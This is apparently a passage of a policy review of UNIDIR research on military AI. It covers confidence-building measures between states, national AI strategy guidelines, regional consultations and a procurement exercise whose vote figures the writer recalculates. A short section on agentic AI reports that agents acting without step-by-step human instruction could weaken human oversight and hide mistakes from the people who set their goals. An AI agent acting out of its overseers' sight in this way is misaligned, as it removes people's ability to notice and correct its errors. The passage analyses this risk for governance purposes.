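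A direct call between the two governments would have the best chance of correcting the belief that an attack is coming. Hotlines and notifications are among the oldest CBMs and appear in Puscas's survey of other fields, but not in her list for AI. States that already have such channels could use them for AI incidents. They would first need to agree on what to report, and a government might doubt a rival that blamed a threatening move on a software error.

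A phone call would come too late once automated systems can fire within seconds, so the rivals would need to have agreed beforehand that certain weapons will not fire without a human decision. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons or principles for high-risk uses could include such a limit. However, outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, because the same weapon can often run with or without human approval.

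CBMs are therefore most likely to help after a false alarm and before a decision to use force, if there is time to talk. They do much less about faulty software or a government that wants to escalate. Puscas recognised these limits in 2022, when she wrote that CBMs do not address the root causes of conflict and that states may deceive one another or apply the measures selectively.

### Do CBMs complement a treaty or replace it?

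Many states support confidence-building measures (CBMs) for autonomous weapons but disagree about their purpose. Puscas reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted in 2022 that CBMs should not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan said in 2023 that such measures are meaningful alongside binding rules, as a complement rather than a replacement.

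She contrasts these positions with those of states that treat CBMs as goals in themselves. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and prioritize CBMs to create better conditions for further progress. Russia referred to the role of CBMs in regional and global security without linking them to a treaty. The United Kingdom argued that a binding instrument could not adequately meet the need for risk reduction and CBMs.

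The British position is closer to Pakistan's than this grouping implies. The United Kingdom also said that CBMs would not rule out a future treaty, and that states would still need CBMs to implement one. Both governments therefore accept that CBMs and a treaty can coexist, but they disagree about which should come first and whether CBMs are worth much without a treaty.

The order matters because opponents of a treaty could present CBMs, like the road map's voluntary norms, as sufficient. Puscas thinks this worry may have led some states to mark down the code of conduct in the survey, because promoting it could weaken their case for binding rules. She thinks CBMs cannot replace arms control treaties but can exist with or without them.

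The November 2026 decision to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons makes it harder to present confidence-building measures (CBMs) as the only realistic option for those weapons. States could now include notifications or exchanges on testing in the instrument. No treaty is in preparation for decision-support systems and other military AI, so CBMs remain one of the few things rival governments could agree on soon.

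### Cyber norms and AI agents

Puscas wrote in 2023 that lessons from cybersecurity might be useful for AI but would not transfer entirely. UNIDIR returned to the subject in September 2026 with *From Cyberspace to AI*, which examines how norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace could inform talks on military AI, including on cooperation, accountability and confidence building.

The 2023 map describes dangers, while norms would set out how states should behave. For example, one norm might be that governments should not tamper with the data that another country's targeting software depends on. This would apply to Puscas's scenario of the civilian buses, in which possible sabotage makes the crisis harder to calm. But a norm is hard to uphold when nobody can tell who broke it. Cyberattacks already present this problem, and military AI could make it worse, since a government could pass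 off a deliberate attack as a malfunction.

The institute's other recent subject is agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions without human instruction at every step. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025), which announced a discussion for General Assembly delegates, described agentic AI as a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. It said that agents could help in fast operations where people are overloaded, but could also weaken human oversight and accountability. UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), published on 5 November, is a full report on the capabilities, risks and governance of such systems.

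Much of the 2023 map still applies to agents. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, also discuss strategic stability, proliferation and escalation. Agents change human–machine interaction more. Most of Puscas's examples involve a person who monitors a system or approves its output, like the Patriot crew or the officer reading an intelligence summary. Someone who gives an agent a goal may never see the steps it takes to reach that goal, and so may have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

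Puscas warned in 2023 that autonomous weapons might fight too fast for people to intervene. Agents could bring the same problem to planning or cyber operations, where one state's software might react to another's before either government knew. States would benefit more from telling each other which actions their agents may not take without a human order than from notifying each other of military exercises, which would not help much with this problem.

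## Afina: national strategies and what states said they need

The diplomats in Puscas's survey rated national AI strategies the most acceptable of her confidence-building measures. Yasmin Afina has worked on what such a strategy should contain. She has also summarised two rounds of regional consultations, in which governments described their worries about military AI and the help they wanted.

### Why she wants every state to have a strategy

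The UN Secretary-General urged states in 2023 to develop strategies for responsible AI. By October 2024, when UNIDIR published Afina's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, more governments were writing AI strategies, but most of these strategies excluded security and defence or barely mentioned them.

Much of her argument is about organisation. The army, the intelligence services and the police may all use AI, sometimes the same product, and a strategy can settle who is responsible for what and who pays. A government can also use it to tell citizens and other governments how it intends to use the technology. States agree that international law applies to military AI but not on how it applies, so a government can also work out its own interpretation as it writes a strategy.

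The 2025 consultations lend this some support. Several states said that having a national position had made it easier to endorse the REAIM summits' documents, while states without one cited that as a reason for not endorsing them. Some also said that separate invitations to different ministries had caused tension within their governments. These are the states' own explanations, and a state may be using an unfinished strategy as a polite excuse for not signing.

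A strategy does not by itself make military AI safer, since a government could write one mainly to speed up its purchases. Afina wants strategies to centre on legal compliance, but her guidelines are voluntary, so a state can leave out whatever it finds inconvenient.

### Writing a strategy and carrying it out

Afina reviewed published strategies and studied guidelines from other fields, including one on national cybersecurity strategies. UNIDIR held four focus groups in early 2024 with officials from all five UN regional groups, and separately consulted companies, academics and civil society. Persi Paoli and Puscas reviewed the draft.

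UNIDIR planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2024 but still called them a draft after its June 2026 conference. It published the final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, on 19 October 2026, covering technical, legal and political considerations. The recommendations below are from Afina's 2024 draft.

The procedural part covers a strategy from the first idea to its revision. A government first decides what it wants from AI and which uses the strategy will cover. It consults its own agencies and outside experts, and assesses the relevant law, ethics, technical standards and security risks. A working group from several agencies then drafts the strategy, and others review it before the government adopts it.

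Afina recommends that states carry out the strategy with a lead agency, an action plan with a budget and deadlines, and a body to oversee progress. Audits would check whether agencies had done what they promised, and regular reviews would lead to new editions of the strategy. She also covers cooperation with other states, where agreements between two allies may be the easiest to reach because they are limited in scope and the subject is sensitive. Neighbours could work together on shared problems such as piracy. She also suggests borrowing ideas from other fields, such as the emergency response teams that deal with cyberattacks.

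Afina leaves governments to decide whether to publish their strategy. Suppose a country wants to use AI to find targets and guard its borders. A public strategy could state that an officer must approve every attack, name the ministry responsible and explain how citizens can complain about surveillance. But if it also listed the systems the army lacks, rivals would learn about those gaps. Afina suggests publishing one version and keeping a fuller one secret, much as she and Persi Paoli propose for military doctrine.

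Afina takes no side on this choice, although two of her main reasons for having a strategy, public oversight and confidence between states, depend on publication. The compromise preserves some of both, but a rival may suspect that the secret version permits what the public one rules out.

The draft's length is a bigger problem. It contains 103 guidelines, 37 on procedure and 66 on substance, with no order of priority. A state that followed them all would need a coordinating body, an oversight body, an emergency response team and probably a licensing body for sales to private buyers. Afina says states should treat a strategy as a first step and not aim for perfection, but a ministry with three officials working on AI would also need to know which guidelines to start with.

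### The twelve themes

The substantive part has twelve themes. Two concern the technology: data practices and the implications of machine learning, such as outputs that nobody can fully explain. Three concern how states obtain and manage it, namely partnerships with companies, transfers between countries, and management from design to disposal. Human resources, legal compliance and ethics are another three. The rest are defence uses, security uses, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and preparation for emergencies.

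The guidelines on data are among the most concrete. Afina wants states to keep a system's test data separate from its training data, and to control developers' access to the test data. Otherwise a company could tune its product to pass the test, and the product might still fail in the field. She also suggests a national repository of approved training data.

Afina pays particular attention to proxy data, which are indirect signs that stand in for something a system cannot observe. Military surveillance relies heavily on them. For instance, software might treat a cluster of parked vehicles and radio signals as evidence of a command post when the building is a hospital with ambulances outside. Afina asks states to set rules for such data and to establish who is accountable for their use. She returned to the subject with her UNIDIR colleague Sarah Grand-Clément in *Bytes and Battles*, which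 deals with the place of data governance in discussions of responsible military AI.

Afina, whose doctorate is on IHL, stresses that states should address it well before a war, because decisions made during design and purchase determine whether a system can comply. She therefore recommends legal reviews while a state buys and tests a system, and throughout the system's life. She also wants states to develop ways to monitor a system and flag any change that might affect its ability to operate lawfully.

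This is sound advice for software that a supplier keeps updating, because a review of last year's version may no longer apply. But compliance is difficult to measure, and Afina calls for clear benchmarks without proposing any. A benchmark could measure how often a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, but it could hardly establish whether the expected harm to civilians in a particular attack would be excessive, because that depends on the military advantage the commander expects.

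### The Security Council briefing

On 4 April 2025, Afina briefed members of the UN Security Council at an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal and produces no Council decisions. According to UNIDIR (2025), she named six priorities: capacity-building, trust, the human role, data, governance over a system's whole life, and preventing AI from destabilising international security.

She also proposed that the Council hold an annual session on AI and that states have inclusive, independent platforms for dialogue. Her other proposals were for countries to share information and good practice within their regions, and for governments to write national AI strategies and review them regularly.

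The last proposal is the only one a government could carry out alone. The call for independent platforms describes a service UNIDIR already provides. Its first global conference had just drawn nearly 500 people in person and more than 1,000 online. UNIDIR would benefit from this proposal, though that does not make it wrong.

### What five regions said

The first regional consultations took place in early 2024 in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online, before that year's REAIM summit. The second round took place between May and December 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina attended all five meetings of the second round and summarised them for UNIDIR in February 2026.

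Governments in every region wanted to comply with international law, reduce risks and work more closely with companies. They also wanted practical help, since earlier summits had produced plenty of principles. Most expected to buy military AI from abroad. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, likewise argues that most states' urgent challenge is to buy and operate these systems without becoming dependent on others.

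Buyers worried that a system trained on foreign data might work badly in local conditions, and that if it failed, a country in the Global South might have no effective legal way to pursue a foreign supplier. Participants asked for an international guideline on procurement, which UNIDIR's framework for companies may eventually help provide.

The regions differed more over which dangers to prioritize. Many African states focused on the spread of AI to armed groups. Participants across the regions said insurgents and criminal gangs used AI for logistics, financing and disinformation as well as fighting. African participants also worried about the effects on local communities, and some wanted governance to start from the harm people suffer.

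In West Asia and the Middle East, several states were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. They met in Islamabad in June 2025, a month after India and Pakistan had exchanged missile and drone strikes. One fear was that AI would speed up a conventional conflict until a government considered using nuclear weapons. The place and date of the meeting may have made this worry more prominent.

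Several Latin American and Caribbean states were concerned about the reference to nuclear weapons in the 2024 REAIM summit's Blueprint for Action. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and they feared that such language could make the weapons seem legitimate. Including it can therefore stop some states from signing, although representatives from other regions thought the link between AI and nuclear weapons was an easy place to begin informal talks.

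States also disagreed about the word "responsible". Some, particularly in Latin America, objected to describing greater lethality as an opportunity and wanted talks to focus on preventing it. Others argued that the nature of modern warfare requires a responsible government to pursue military AI, within the law. The two sides want different things from the process, so better drafting cannot settle the disagreement.

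Afina's summary is good evidence of the range of views but weaker evidence of how common each one is, because she usually attributes a point to "a number of participants" without giving a figure. Spain and South Korea, two of the organisers, also funded the study, which matters most for its favourable findings about REAIM. For example, African participants credited the 2024 consultations with encouraging the national strategies that followed, but some governments might have written theirs anyway.

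### Buying three systems in two months

At each 2025 consultation, UNIDIR ran an exercise about a fictional conflict that was getting worse. The participants, who included some people from outside government, played officials with two months to buy three systems:

- electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of stealth drones to track smuggled goods (uncrewed boats or other maritime vehicles in the Asia-Pacific version);
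- a decision-support system to advise commanders, including on the use of force.

UNIDIR gave them ten assurance measures, which are conditions a buyer can set to check or keep control of a system. Each person had three votes per system. Afina converted the votes into percentages for each region. The table shows the lowest and highest regional shares:

| Assurance measure | Electronic warfare (%) | Drone swarm (%) | Decision support (%) |
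|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 3.0–23.3 | 6.5–25.0 | 16.1–18.5 |
| Regular performance reviews | 12.6–20.8 | 15.6–18.5 | 8.8–16.1 |
| Audits by an independent third party | 0–13.3 | 0–4.5 | 1.1–16.1 |
| Full control of maintenance | 3.3–17.0 | 3.1–16.7 | 0–14.7 |
| Full control of decommissioning | 0–2.2 | 3.0–6.5 | 0–4.4 |
| Access to training data and test records | 0–20.7 | 9.4–18.2 | 3.2–17.1 |
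| Digital forensics after an incident | 3.7–18.2 | 6.1–9.4 | 7.0–19.4 |
| Supplier's duty to keep the system reliable | 13.3–29.2 | 12.5–23.9 | 7.4–20.9 |
| Supplier's duty to disclose new weaknesses | 10.6–14.7 | 4.2–15.6 | 3.2–20.0 |
| A backdoor for the supplier to find weaknesses | 0–2.1 | 0–4.5 | 0–1.6 |

Among the measures that drew many votes, the regions agreed most closely on legal reviews of the decision-support system. Participants said that such a system could affect how commanders apply IHL and so directly affect civilians. In West Asia and the Middle East, legal reviews received only 3% of the votes for electronic warfare but 17.6% for decision support.

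Afina concludes that states adjust their safeguards to what a system does, and pay more attention to law and transparency for decision support. The votes on legal reviews fit this pattern in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and West Asia and the Middle East. But legal reviews got their largest share of the vote for electronic warfare in Europe and North America, and for the drones in Latin America and the Caribbean.

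Some of the measures also conflicted with each other. Many participants wanted their countries to take over maintenance completely, but most of them said their countries lacked the staff and technology. A supplier would also struggle to guarantee the reliability of a system it no longer maintained. Independent audits could provide the missing expertise, but participants worried about protecting secrets. They suggested vetting the auditors or giving the job to a parliamentary body.

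### How far the votes can be trusted

Afina does not give the number of votes, but the percentages make it possible to estimate them. For example, 29.2% is 7 votes out of 24. The vote totals and numbers of people below are calculations from her electronic warfare figures, while the shares are hers:

| Region | Votes | People, at three votes each | Access to data and records (%) | Control of maintenance (%) | Reliability (%) | Performance reviews (%) |
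|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 135 | 45 | 20.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 95 | about 32 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| West Asia and Middle East | 66 | 22 | 18.2 | 13.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Europe and North America | 30 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24 | 8 | 0 | 8.3 | 29.2 | 20.8 |

These are the smallest totals that fit. Twice as many votes would also fit, but only if every measure in a region had received an even number of votes, which is unlikely. So the results for Europe and North America probably come from about ten people, and those for Latin America and the Caribbean from about eight.

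Afina writes that converting the votes into percentages gives each participant's vote equal weight. This is true within a region, but her comparisons between regions give each region equal weight regardless of how many people voted. One vote changes the Latin American result by about four percentage points and the African result by less than one.

Access to training data and test records ranks second for electronic warfare if every vote counts equally, with 57 of 350 votes, but fifth if every region counts equally.

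Some of the study's conclusions also do not match its figures. Afina says the votes on electronic warfare concentrated "most consistently" on access to this information, control of maintenance and reliability. Nobody in the Latin American group voted for access, and three of the five regions gave maintenance less than 9%. Of the three, only reliability did well in every region. Performance reviews, which she does not list, received at least 12.6% in every region.

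She also says that no region gave independent audits a significant share for electronic warfare, but the Europe and North America region gave them 13.3%, the same share as reliability. It gave them 16.1% for decision support, and later in the study she describes the region as open to such audits. The region's figures for decision support add up to only 93.4%, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

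Afina cautions that the votes indicate priorities at the meetings, not regional positions. For the two smallest groups, a difference of several percentage points may reflect one person's choice. The safest finding is that few people in any region used a vote on decommissioning or a supplier's backdoor. They had only three votes each and a two-month deadline, so this does not mean they thought decommissioning was unimportant.

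### When something goes wrong

In the second part of the exercise, which the European and North American group skipped for lack of time, participants investigated an incident. The AI system had at first worked as intended, but its use still had unintended consequences. Participants then had to consider a malfunction.

Some of their most useful suggestions concerned what a commander sees on the screen. A decision-support system should show whether civilians are present and how much harm an attack might cause them. If it displays a "success rate", the commander needs to know what counts as success, because a strike that destroys its target but also kills a family next door could otherwise be counted as one.

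Participants also proposed zones around protected sites where a system could not operate, and a way to shut the system down. For investigations, they wanted clear records of how people had reached their decisions, and contracts that specified when the supplier would be liable. A buyer has to ask for most of these things before signing, which is hard to do in two months without an existing procurement policy.
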